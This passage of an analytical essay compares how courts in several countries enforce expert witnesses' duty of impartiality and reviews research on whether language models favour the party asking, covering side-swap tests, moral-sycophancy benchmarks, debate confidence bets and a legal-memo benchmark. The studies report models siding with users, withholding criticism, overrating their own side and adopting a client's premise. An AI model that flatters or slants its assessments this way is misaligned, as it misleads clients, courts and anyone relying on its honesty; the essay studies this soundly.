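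Given the same research, his confidence about payment looks a little too strong. Probably all of the experts in Murrie's 2013 experiment would have passed the Canadian test, because they would have understood the duty and been willing to perform it, yet on average their scores favoured the side that had hired them. An expert whose judgement has drifted towards the hiring side might count as "unable" to perform the duty, but an experimental average can't establish that a particular expert is unable.

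Doubts that fall short of the threshold still matter when the judge weighs the benefits of the evidence against its risks. The Canadian Bar Association's *Expert or advocate* discusses *Bruff-Murphy v Gunawardena* (2017), in which the trial judge thought a defence expert had acted as an advocate but neither excluded the evidence nor warned the jury. Ontario's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. *How and When to Safeguard the Independence of the Expert* (Shadbolt, 2021) discusses four other Ontario cases in which courts refused to admit expert evidence. By contrast, Lerners' *Expert Bias* describes a case about a stage collapse. The court heard two government employees who had helped to investigate the collapse, because nobody had shown that they were actually biased.

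### Australia and the United States: weight and reliability

The Federal Court of Australia attaches a code of conduct for expert witnesses to its practice note on expert evidence. Under the code, an expert is not an advocate and has a "paramount duty" to assist the court impartially, which overrides any duty to the client. Experts must state in their reports that they have read the code and agree to be bound by it. They must also declare that they have made all the inquiries they consider appropriate and have not knowingly withheld anything significant. When the court orders opposing experts to confer, they must ignore any instruction to avoid agreement.

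The Australian duty closely resembles the English one, but Australian judges are less ready to exclude an expert who breaks it. The Supreme Court of Canada noted that in Australia an expert's objectivity generally affects the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. It cited a ruling by an appeal court in Victoria that having an interest in the case does not in itself disqualify an expert.

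American federal courts start from a different question. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

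An amendment added the "more likely than not" wording in December 2023. The drafting committee thought many judges had wrongly left juries to assess weaknesses in an expert's basis or reasoning. Federal appeal courts have since reinforced the stricter reading. In *EcoFactor v Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages because the licence agreements a damages expert relied on did not support his account of what earlier licensees had agreed to pay. In *Engilis v Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that judges should presume expert testimony admissible. Both courts were concerned with the basis for the expert's opinion, not the expert's loyalties.

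Rule 702 does not mention independence. The Supreme Court of Canada found that American federal courts treat an expert's independence as a matter of weight, and that a party can testify as an expert in its own case. But Lord Collins, reviewing American decisions in *Jones v Kaney*, concluded that American experts also owe the court truthful and competent evidence.

A reliability test can detect partisanship that leads an expert to use bad methods, such as ignoring half the data, but it is less suited to detecting a small bias in how an expert applies an accepted method. In Murrie's experiment, the average gap between the two sides' scores was no bigger than the checklist's ordinary measurement error. A judge who saw only one of the reports would have had little reason to think its score unreliable.

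### Germany: the court's own expert

Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, the court selects the expert unless the parties agree on a particular person, whom the court must then appoint. The court also directs the expert's work and can specify which facts the expert should assume. An expert who takes the oath swears to give the opinion impartially and to the best of their knowledge and conscience.

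In Germany, a party can challenge a court-appointed expert on the same grounds as a judge, including circumstances that justify distrust of the expert's impartiality. The appearance of bias is therefore enough to disqualify an expert there, but not in Canada. The difference makes sense because a German court can appoint another expert, whereas a Canadian party that loses its expert may have no evidence left on that issue. Parties in Germany can still commission private reports, but courts treat these as part of the party's own argument.

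The German Civil Code also lets either party claim damages from a court-appointed expert who gave an incorrect opinion deliberately or through gross negligence, if the court based its decision on that opinion.

### How courts and professions punish a breach

A court's mildest response to a partisan expert is to give the evidence less weight. This response also best suits experts who have drifted toward the side that hired them, because a judge can discount an opinion without finding that the expert lied. In *Muyepa v Ministry of Defence* (2022), the judge criticised some of the claimant's five experts as partisan, as Regan recounts in *Errant Experts*.

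Exclusion is harsher, since it leaves the party without the evidence. Regan also describes *Dana v Freudenberg* (2021), an English claim for £11.2 million that the claimant won after the judge excluded all three of the defendant's experts. Their statements of truth had the wrong wording, and their reports lacked the required statement about their duties.

Experts may also have to pay costs themselves. In *Phillips and others v Symes and others* (i-law), claimants accused a consultant psychiatrist of seriously breaching his duties to the court. The court made him a party to the case solely so that they could seek their costs from him. It held that he needed no warning beyond the one in his own declaration. Lord Hope later described such orders as a remedy for evidence that an expert gives recklessly and "in flagrant disregard" of the duty.

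Courts do not always make a client pay extra costs because its expert performed poorly. The law firm Fenwick Elliott reports a case in which Mr Justice Fraser found that an expert's approach "left much to be desired", but held that this alone did not justify ordering the client to pay costs on the "indemnity" basis, which is more generous to the other side. He also warned of a "worrying trend" of experts failing in their duties, which suggests that the rules have not been enough to prevent such failures.

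The English Court of Appeal held in *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) that professional bodies can discipline experts over their evidence. Lord Collins considered disciplinary action a more serious threat than a lawsuit, because an expert is usually insured against negligence claims but can lose a livelihood and reputation in a disciplinary case. Experts who deliberately mislead the court can also be prosecuted for perjury, although he thought perjury would be very difficult to prove.

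### *Jones v Kaney* and the fear of being sued

In March 2001, a driver knocked down a motorcyclist named Jones in Liverpool. Jones's solicitors retained Kaney, a clinical psychologist, to report on his psychological injuries. In July 2003 she wrote that he had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In December 2004 she wrote that he no longer had all the symptoms needed for the diagnosis, but still had depression and some symptoms of PTSD. By then the opposing insurer had accepted liability, so only the amount of compensation was in dispute. Its psychiatrist thought that Jones was exaggerating his physical symptoms.

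The court ordered the two experts to confer and prepare a joint statement. They spoke by telephone, the insurer's psychiatrist wrote a draft, and Kaney signed it unchanged. According to the statement, the experts agreed that Jones had suffered an adjustment reaction that fell short of depression or PTSD. It also recorded that Kaney had found him "deceptive and deceitful".

When Jones's solicitors challenged her, Kaney said she had not seen the other expert's reports before the call. She said the draft did not reflect what she had agreed, but she had felt under some pressure to sign it. Her own view was that Jones had been evasive rather than deceptive, and had suffered from PTSD but since recovered. The court refused to let Jones replace her, and he settled for significantly less than he believed he would otherwise have received.

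The courts assumed that these allegations by Jones were true only so that they could decide whether he could sue. Existing law was against him. In *Stanton v Callaghan*, an engineer had advised homeowners that their subsiding house needed underpinning at about £77,000, then agreed with the insurers' expert that a £21,000 repair would be enough. The Court of Appeal held that the homeowners could not sue him, because experts should be free to make proper concessions without fearing that their clients would treat a change of mind as evidence of negligence.

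Kaney's barrister relied on the same reasoning. He argued that an expert who can be sued by the client over a damaging concession will hesitate to make one even when the evidence requires it, so the duty of care to the client would weaken the duty to the court. Of the two dissenting judges, Lord Hope saw "an obvious conflict" between the duties. Lady Hale thought that liability might discourage hired guns, but might also pressure experts to stick to their earlier opinions. She didn't think anyone could say which effect would be stronger.

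The UK Supreme Court abolished the immunity by five votes to two. The majority answered mainly that the two duties do not conflict, because an expert promises the client to do the job of an expert witness with reasonable skill and care, and that job includes helping the court impartially. An honest concession within the range of reasonable expert opinion therefore satisfies both duties. Lord Dyson added that an honest opinion outside that range breaches the duty to the client but not the duty to the court. Lady Justice Carr similarly said in a later case, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *The expert*, that a fully independent expert gives the client "the best possible service".

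The majority also argued that immunity had evidently not made experts candid, since hired guns had been common under it. English barristers had lost a similar immunity about a decade earlier, and Lord Phillips had seen no decline in their readiness to put their duty to the court first. He also thought that few disappointed clients could bring a hopeless claim, since they would need another expert to support it. Lord Brown expected liability to make experts more careful not to overstate the client's case at the start, in case they had to retreat later.

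The answer about duties is convincing as law, because a client who sues over a reasonable and honest concession should lose. But it doesn't show how experts behave when they are worried about being sued, and neither side had empirical evidence on that. The court saw a survey in which 92 of 106 experts said they would continue to act if their immunity were substantially reduced, but it didn't cover whether they would make concessions. Jones's own case was also a weak test, because on his account Kaney had signed a statement she did not believe, which would have been a failure towards the court as well as towards him.

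Liability can also discourage overstatement, because a client who pursues a bad case on an expert's optimistic advice may lose heavily and sue. But it discourages excessive concessions more strongly. Dr Adler's client can claim against her if she unreasonably concedes too much and the client loses money, but has no reason to sue if she unreasonably claims too much and the insurer believes her. The insurer, which overpaid, cannot sue her either, because *Jones v Kaney* preserved an expert's immunity from claims by the other side. The objection therefore has some force, although experts probably favour their clients more often because they hope for further work from the same lawyers than because they fear a lawsuit.

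The ruling left in place experts' immunity from defamation claims over their evidence. Kingsley Napley's *Jones v Kaney and Baxendale-Walker v Middleton* (2011) describes a case less than a month later in which an English judge upheld experts' immunity against other claims. American states have split on whether clients can sue their expert witnesses. Courts in Washington state kept the immunity in 1989, partly because they feared that liability would encourage experts to take extreme positions for their clients. Courts in California, Pennsylvania, Louisiana and several other states allowed clients to sue.

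### What the duty presupposes

The English rules define an expert as "a person" who has received instructions to give or prepare expert evidence, and much of the duty depends on the expert being a person. The expert must understand that the duty to the court comes before any obligation to the client, and must be able to act on that when the two conflict. When signing the report, the expert must sincerely state their own beliefs. Lawyers can then question the expert about the reasoning, and the expert has money, a career and ultimately liberty at stake.

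A language model can produce the words of the declaration without meeting these conditions. Nobody can fine it, strike it off a professional register or imprison it for contempt. Its answers to questions about its reasoning may not describe how it reached its conclusion. The "able and willing" test is also a poor fit for a model, because a Canadian judge normally relies on the expert's own acknowledgement of the duty, and a model will acknowledge almost any duty if instructed to.

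Some parts of the law depend less on whether a person or a model produced the opinion. A reader can check a model's report for unstated assumptions and missing contrary facts, just as with a human's. A judge can give the report less weight or exclude it, which penalises the party that offered it. Rule 702's questions about data and method also make sense for a model. The acid test is even easier to apply to a model than to a person, because the model can be run again for the other side (a side-swap test).

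The duty is also incomplete when a human expert relies on a model. Suppose Dr Adler uses one to score the injured worker's medical records. The English practice direction requires her to say who carried out any test behind her report and to give "the qualifications of that person", which assumes a human assistant. If the model was biased towards the claimant and Adler did not notice, she could honestly sign every statement in her report and still give the court a partisan score.

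## Whether models favour the party that asks

Christian and Mazor tested two language models by swapping which party to a dispute was the user. They were studying sycophancy rather than litigation, but their test is the closest published counterpart to the experiments on retained experts.

### One dispute, two users

The researchers used 60 disputes in 15 categories, including overhanging trees, unwashed dishes, inheritance, loans and child custody. Each dispute had one fixed set of facts and two paragraphs describing them, one from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both paragraphs, one labelled "my side of the story" and the other "their side". The model was asked whether it would side with "me" or "them" and had to answer only "You" or "Them". Swapping the labels makes the other party the user without changing either account.

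The researchers also ran each dispute with the two accounts in both orders, making four versions of each dispute and 240 prompts in all. They had to balance the order because position alone can affect a model's answer. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026), which presents factual questions as a bet between the user and a friend, reports that models favour whichever answer comes last. If the user's account always came last, this effect would look like bias towards the user.

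Christian and Mazor did not simply count verdicts, but compared the probabilities of "You" and "Them" as the model's next word. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two is a difference in logits. Zero means that the answers are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a dispute between A and B, the effect of being the user is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(A \mid A \text{ asks})}{P(B \mid A \text{ asks})} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid B \text{ asks})}{P(B \mid B \text{ asks})}$$

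where P(A | A asks) is the probability that the model sides with A when A is the user.

On average, Δ was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Making A rather than B the user therefore multiplied the odds of a verdict for A by roughly ten million with Qwen and 11,000 with GPT-4.1. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise treat as evenly balanced, an effect of this size would make it side with the user about 99% of the time, whether that was A or B.

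These numbers may make the lean look more decisive than it was. Suppose GPT-4.1 would favour A by six logits if it didn't know who was asking. An average lean would raise that to 10.7 logits when A asks and lower it to 1.3 when B asks, so the model would favour A both times. The average Δ doesn't measure how many verdicts changed. Logits also exaggerate small differences between near-certainties. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes 4.6 logits, as much as going from 50% to 99%.

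Christian and Mazor's effect sizes (d), 3.42 for Qwen and 1.18 for GPT-4.1, are not comparable with the 0.55 to 0.85 that Murrie's team found in psychologists' PCL-R scores. Murrie's team divided the gap between the two sides by the spread of scores among experts, while Christian and Mazor's standard errors imply that they divided by the spread of Δ across disputes. A high d in Christian and Mazor's experiment therefore means that the lean was consistent from one dispute to the next, and shows little about how large the lean was compared with ordinary disagreement between assessors.

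Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. GPT-4.1's Δ had a standard deviation of about eight logits, which would put roughly one dispute in eight below zero if the values followed a bell curve. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias against one user does not offset a bias towards another, because each decision can do harm by itself. The same is true of litigants. A model that leaned towards half its clients and against the other half would have an average Δ of zero but still be unfit to assess any client's case.

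A selection effect can't explain the gap, because Christian and Mazor observed both halves of Δ. A user who passes on an opponent's account in full may seem the more reasonable of the two, which might justify a small lean in the user's favour, but hardly one that multiplies the odds by thousands.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. A person who asks "would you side with me?" may want support as much as an opinion on the merits, and the model had no way to answer that both parties had a point. Lawyers would instead ask Dr Adler, the claimant's doctor in the injury-file example, how much capacity for work the claimant has lost, and why. Nobody has measured how many points on her scale a lean of nine logits would correspond to.

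### When a model clears both people

A larger set of tests uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were "the asshole". In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts in which the forum had judged the writer not to be at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the viewpoint of the other person, who was at fault. Then they gave each model the two versions separately and told it to answer only whether the narrator was in the wrong. They counted a pair as moral sycophancy if the model cleared both narrators.

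Across 11 models, this happened in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small open model Llama-3-8B. Larger models in the Llama and Mistral families did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

The test does not isolate the user's identity as Christian and Mazor's does, so it does not establish that models side with the user about half the time. Each narrator tells only their own side, so the model reads different evidence each time. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model that clears both may be responding to what each chose to mention.

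The model may also be lenient to everyone. A model that cleared 69% of narrators at random would clear both people in 48% of pairs.

One of Cheng and colleagues' results suggests that these explanations account for much of the rate. As a possible remedy, they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared as a party to the quarrel. The rate should have fallen sharply if models were mainly favouring the user, but it went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rewriting may not have hidden the user completely, since the researchers noticed some other models still addressing the user as "you" after similar changes to ordinary requests for advice. Even so, who is asking doesn't seem to explain most of the double acquittals.

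In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week training project, Wang (2026) checked the flipped posts and found that 52% had lost important details. If GPT-4o dropped the detail that put the narrator in the wrong, a model that clears the narrator may be right on the facts it was given. Keeping only the faithful pairs cut the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

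A party's AI will often be in a similar position, because it reads the file the party's lawyers put together. ELEPHANT is therefore useful evidence that a one-sided file can produce a one-sided opinion. But such an opinion may not mean that the model favours the party, because a neutral assessor who read only that file might reach the same view.

### Newer models and the chat window

Developers offer most models to the public through a chat website or app, and to programmers through an interface (an API) that connects the model to their own software. Most research uses the API, but the chat version may have hidden instructions, memory and safety features that change its answers.

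*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares the two on 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs. The researchers collected the chat answers in May 2026, asking every question three times in fresh conversations. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
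| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the rate was much higher in the chat version than through the API. For DeepSeek, it was 39 points lower. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 91% of the chat results were the same on all three attempts. Random variation in the API answers doesn't explain the differences either, since the conclusions held with the randomness setting at zero on the three models that allowed it. The researchers could not tell which feature of the chat versions was responsible.

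The API column can also be compared with the rates Cheng and colleagues measured in 2025 for earlier models from the same four developers. Google's rate fell from 15% to 11% and OpenAI's from 22% for GPT-5 to 20%, while Anthropic's rose from 15% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 65% to 82%. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and purpose as well as age, but it shows no sign that the problem was fading as models improved. Results like these also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as the default in ChatGPT while the researchers were still collecting answers.

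For disputes, the difference between the columns may matter more than either number. An injured worker who asks ChatGPT about a settlement offer gets the chat version. The insurer's lawyers are more likely to use a legal product, whose maker accesses a model through the API and adds its own instructions. The two sides could therefore get different amounts of flattery from the same underlying model, and neither column predicts how the legal product would behave.

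### The user's own story and a stranger's

The studies so far compare one party with the other, whereas *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* compares models' replies to a party with their comments on a stranger. The researchers gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum, presenting each post in two ways. In one, they asked the model to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five versions of the request and taking the majority view. In the other, they sent the post as an ordinary message from the user, with no request attached. Another model, GPT-4.1, then labelled whether each reply implied that the person had done wrong, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

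In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it, pushed the other jurors, and was pleased that the man was now serving 18 years. A model evaluating the narrator called this conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, the model began by remarking on how surprising the experience must have been, and suggested only that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

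When a model had judged a post's narrator to be in the wrong, it often withheld that judgement from the user. The rate ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. Shifts in the other direction were rare (4.0% for Llama, 3.5% for GPT-5 and none for Claude), and random variation would have produced more of them.

However, only the version about a stranger asked the model for an evaluation, so the two conditions differ in more than the narrator. A reply that sympathised with the user and gave no opinion counted as clearing them, although the model may have said nothing critical because nobody had asked. The results for Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the request matters. In Cheng and colleagues' test, which required a verdict in both versions, moving the story from the first person to the third barely changed how often the model cleared both people. In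 this test, where only one version asked for an evaluation, the same model dropped nearly half of its criticisms. The two studies measure different things, so this is not proof, but part of the effect is probably reluctance to volunteer criticism rather than a changed opinion.

The results were similar for a second set of posts, in which people shared unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion presented as a stranger's almost never endorsed it when it was presented as the user's. They more often found some merit in it or took no position.

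This is still a fault in an adviser, since a client may not know to ask about the weaknesses in a case. An adviser who sees weaknesses and doesn't mention them does about as much damage as one who has convinced himself there are none. It is less clear that the finding applies to expert reports, since the lawyers who commission them do ask for an evaluation.

When the researchers told the models that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of criticisms that disappeared rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress added 10.3 points and joy added 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most affected, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. People who are injured, divorcing or out of work are often distressed, and they tend to mention it when they describe their case. A model might therefore give these litigants, who most need candour, less frank advice than it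 would give an insurance company, which wouldn't mention emotions. Nobody has tested this in a dispute with an institution on the other side.

### From users to clients

No published experiment appears to give a model a legal file and swap which side the user is on. Christian and Mazor's test, which always shows the model both accounts, also appears not to have been repeated on any model released in 2026. The newer models have been tested only on ELEPHANT, which uses one-sided stories.

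Some of Christian and Mazor's 60 disputes could end up in court, especially those about inheritance, loans and custody. But the models read only two short paragraphs about each, with no statute, contract, medical records or burden of proof. More documents might leave the models less room to favour one party, or might give them more points to choose from in that party's support.

Two studies of legal questions come fairly close to testing this. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests whether misleading legal material sways models. The researchers instructed a model to rewrite the legal context of a question to make a wrong answer look plausible without stating it, for instance by changing the date a rule took effect or who it covers. An opponent's slanted brief might mislead a model in a similar way. However, the study does not vary whom the model is helping.

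*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far the parties' arguments persuade models that decide cases. It starts from the premise that a fair decision-maker must be open to persuasion by either side. A changed verdict is therefore not always a sign of bias, because the model may have rightly responded to a better argument from B's lawyer. A side-swap test avoids confusing persuasion with bias because the arguments stay the same.

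Research on moral dilemmas hints at which legal questions would be most exposed to allegiance effects. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded eight models' positions on a seven-point scale and then showed them arguments for other positions. The models moved readily towards views close to their own and much less towards distant ones. In 157 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved towards a view four or more points away. The pattern did not hold for simple factual questions, on which one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, never changed its position. If legal judgements follow the same pattern, a party's position would influence models most on close questions of judgement and least on matters of record. Murrie's psychologists also differed more on the PCL-R than on the factual Static-99R. But Wang and Koch varied the argument and not the client, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

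Even a perfect legal version of Christian and Mazor's experiment would only measure what happens when the *user* changes sides. In their prompts, the same person types the question, has a stake in the answer and receives it. In legal work, a solicitor often types the question, the client has the stake, and the answer may go to an expert or a court. Christian and Mazor's result doesn't automatically carry over from "my side" to "my client's side", because the solicitor's self-image is hardly at risk if the client turns out to be wrong.

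Wang and Koch found that the same position influenced a model more when they labelled it as the model's own earlier answer than when they attributed it to someone else. A model might lean less towards a client than towards a user, since there is nobody in the conversation to please. It might instead lean more, if it treats the mention of a client as a cue to argue like a lawyer.

A chatbot on the insurer's claims page would lean towards the injured worker if it behaved as GPT-4.1 did in most of the 60 disputes. None of these experiments gave the model a role instruction, so they cannot show whether the insurer's instructions would outweigh that lean.

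## What models do when told to represent a side

A role instruction can change what a model writes for its side, such as a brief or a list of supporting arguments. It can also change the model's estimates, such as the chance of winning or the size of an effect, when someone wants its honest view. Only the second change would count as drift, but experiments on role instructions often mix the two.

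### Summaries of Swiss court decisions

Cho and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Half the decisions were from criminal law and half from private law, which covers disputes between individuals or companies. Each model summarised every decision under four prompts. One prompt assigned no role, one assigned the role of judge, and the other two assigned opposing sides. These were a prosecutor and a defence attorney in criminal cases, and attorneys for clients in the plaintiff's and the respondent's position in private ones.

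Other models then did the measuring. They listed the relevant facts and the points of legal reasoning in each decision, and labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence (in private cases, to the plaintiff). They also checked which items each summary included. The favourability score is

$$F = \frac{\text{favourable items included}}{\text{all favourable items}} - \frac{\text{unfavourable items included}}{\text{all unfavourable items}}$$

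A score of zero means that the summary kept the same share of both.

The summaries written in the attorney roles included fewer of the facts than the judge's or the no-role summaries, even though o1's were much longer. Its defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its no-role summaries of the same decisions. The extra words were probably argument. The defence prompt limited the facts to those behind the client's arguments, so a model that left out the others was following the prompt.

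The differences in favourability scores are small. The table gives the scores for criminal decisions in percentage points, where a positive score means favourable to the defence. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the labelling separately. The last row is for summaries that legal experts wrote for a Swiss law blog, which the researchers used as a real-world baseline.

| Summary written as | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
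|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Human experts' blog | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

On facts, the no-role summaries favoured the defence more than the defence attorney's summaries did, and the defence attorney's scores were identical to the human experts'. A summary written without a role instruction therefore can't be assumed to be neutral. Cho and colleagues suggest that it may implicitly side with whoever is seeking relief or defending against charges.

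The gap is clearer in legal reasoning, at about seven points between the defence attorney and the prosecutor. But the prosecutor's prompt followed Swiss law in requiring attention to both incriminating and exculpatory facts, while the defence attorney's asked for one side's arguments.

The private-law cases were the most symmetrical comparison in the experiment and gave the weakest evidence of a lean. The two attorneys' prompts differed only in which party the client resembled, so this was effectively a side-swap test. The plaintiff's attorney included relatively more facts that helped the plaintiff than the respondent's attorney did, by 1.6 points on GPT-4o's labels and 2.5 on DeepSeek's. On reasoning, the gap was 0.6 points in the expected direction with one labeller and 2.4 points in the opposite direction with the other. Changing the combination of models used in the measurement moved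 the scores by about as much.

Human readers saw a much stronger slant than the inclusion count showed. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the decisions. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The difference can arise because a summary can mention a damaging fact only to explain it away, which a lawyer would recognise as advocacy even though it would look like balance in an inclusion count. The defence prompt had asked for such rebuttals.

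In an earlier check in the same study, the researchers asked a model to score the bias of each summary from 0 to 10, but the scoring prompt revealed which role the summary was supposed to support. Even the judge's summaries scored about 6.5, and the attorneys' scored only about half a point higher, so most of the score had little to do with taking sides.

The comparison between prosecutor and judge comes closest to detecting slant that the prompt didn't request, because both prompts asked for the facts and then the legal arguments, and both called for even-handedness. The prosecutor's summaries were less favourable to the defence than the judge's on all four measures, by between 0.8 and 2.5 points. The difference is tiny, if it is real. The experiment is good evidence that models will write advocacy on request, but only weak evidence that a role changes their assessment of what a case contains.

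### Private confidence in a debate

A better way to separate advocacy from assessment is to ask the model for both. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After every speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained its reasoning, hidden from its opponent. The models had to be partisan in their speeches but had no audience to persuade when they placed their bets.

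The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which each side wrote before seeing anything from the other. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

Estimates that give each side a 75% chance of winning cannot both be right, because exactly one side wins and the true chances must add up to 100%. The estimates add up to 150%, so at least one is too high by 25 points or more.

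Someone might reply that the two sides knew different things, and that sensible people with different information can disagree. That could excuse a pair of high bets in one debate, but it can't excuse the average. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so half of all debaters win, however unevenly matched they are. Well-calibrated bets would therefore average 50%. If qA and qB are the average bets on the two sides, the average overconfidence is

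$$\frac{q_A + q_B}{2} - 50\%$$

which comes to about 33 percentage points by the end of the debates. This calculation doesn't require knowing who won any particular debate. That is fortunate, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The models might have been confident because they rated themselves as better debaters than their opponents, rather than because they rated their side as stronger. Prasad and Nguyen tested this by having models debate identical copies of themselves and telling them in the prompt that the opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%.

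Another possible explanation for the high bets is a habit of choosing certain numbers. Trained chatbots often give ratings around seven out of ten, which would produce high bets on both sides without any loyalty. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the opening bets averaged 50.0%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%. The habit may therefore explain part of the high starting point, but it doesn't explain why confidence then rose to 57.1% as the models read their opponents' arguments.

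The order of the speeches doesn't explain the rise either. At each bet, a model had seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This might have made its own case look stronger, but the gap didn't grow from the first bet to the last.

This is the most direct evidence so far that taking a side changes a model's private estimate as well as its public argument. It falls short of an allegiance effect as defined for experts. Each model was judging its own performance, so its confidence in itself is hard to separate from its confidence in its side. The experiment had no condition in which a model worked for one side without giving the speeches, and such a model might be less confident. It also didn't include a neutral model's estimate of the odds. The ten models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are also several generations old.

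Overconfidence of this size would matter if it carried over to settlement advice. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a standard economic model of litigation, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by enough to outweigh what they would save by settling. To use invented figures, suppose the injured warehouse worker would receive £100,000 if she won and nothing if she lost, and a trial would cost each side £15,000. If both sides put her chance at 50%, she expects £35,000 from a trial after costs and the insurer expects to spend £65,000, so any settlement between those figures would leave both better off than a trial.

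If each side's AI is 83% confident of winning, the claimant expects £68,000 after costs and the insurer expects to spend only £32,000, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Litigants and their lawyers already tend to overrate their own cases, and AI advisers could make this worse. But these models were debating policy, and we don't know whether they would be as confident about a compensation claim.

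A more direct test would ask a model to value the same claim once for the claimant and once for the insurer. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) ran a test that partly resembles this in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the fairest way to divide goods, and sometimes money, among several people. All four models' answers changed when the model was one of the recipients, while human participants' answers did not change significantly. However, the model had a share of its own to consider in that study, which an AI acting for a client would not.

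### Advice built on the client's story

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as lawyers would question a client's theory of what happened and why the client should win. Twenty-five legal experts took 461 Chinese and US court cases and wrote two versions of each fact, one as the client believed it and one as the court recorded it. The versions conflicted for about two-thirds of the facts.

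One model played the client, answering only from the client's beliefs. The model under test could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo, and never saw the court record. A panel of AI judges compared the memo with that record. Human legal experts agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the panel's scoring decisions.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 26 models on legal reasoning, but only 0.562 out of 1. That score is the average of 0.583 for how well the memo handled the facts, including those the client had wrong, and 0.541 for how well it addressed the legal issues. Missing information only partly explains the low score, since GPT-5.5 had covered about 84% of the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440 on legal reasoning.

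In a dispute over pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a careful memo that still scored poorly. The client believed that an employer had underpaid a year-end bonus by treating the client as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. The model asked about the contract, the job change, the salary records and the related companies. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and the judges found support for everything it claimed, but it scored 0.1 for handling the facts and zero for the legal issues.

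The memo started from the client's premise that this was a case of unpaid wages. It discussed time limits and preserving evidence, and treated an entry on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer owed the money. The harder question was whether anyone had ever promised the bonus. A competent lawyer would have asked whether a written policy created a right to it, whether the amount depended on job title, and whether the company that later employed the client was legally a separate employer. The client needed to know that the claim would probably fail.

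This memo would have passed a check for invented facts. So would an expert's report that is accurate in every sentence but assumes the client's version of the main question. Zhang and colleagues call the general pattern legal sycophancy and look for it in memos that cover many facts but correct few of them.

That signal can't establish an allegiance effect, because the researchers never swapped the client. To measure Δ, they would also need to have the same model advise the employer, starting from the employer's beliefs. It might have adopted the employer's theory just as readily, which would show that it accepts whichever client's account it is given. Or it might have made similar mistakes about bonuses for either client, which would suggest weak legal reasoning.

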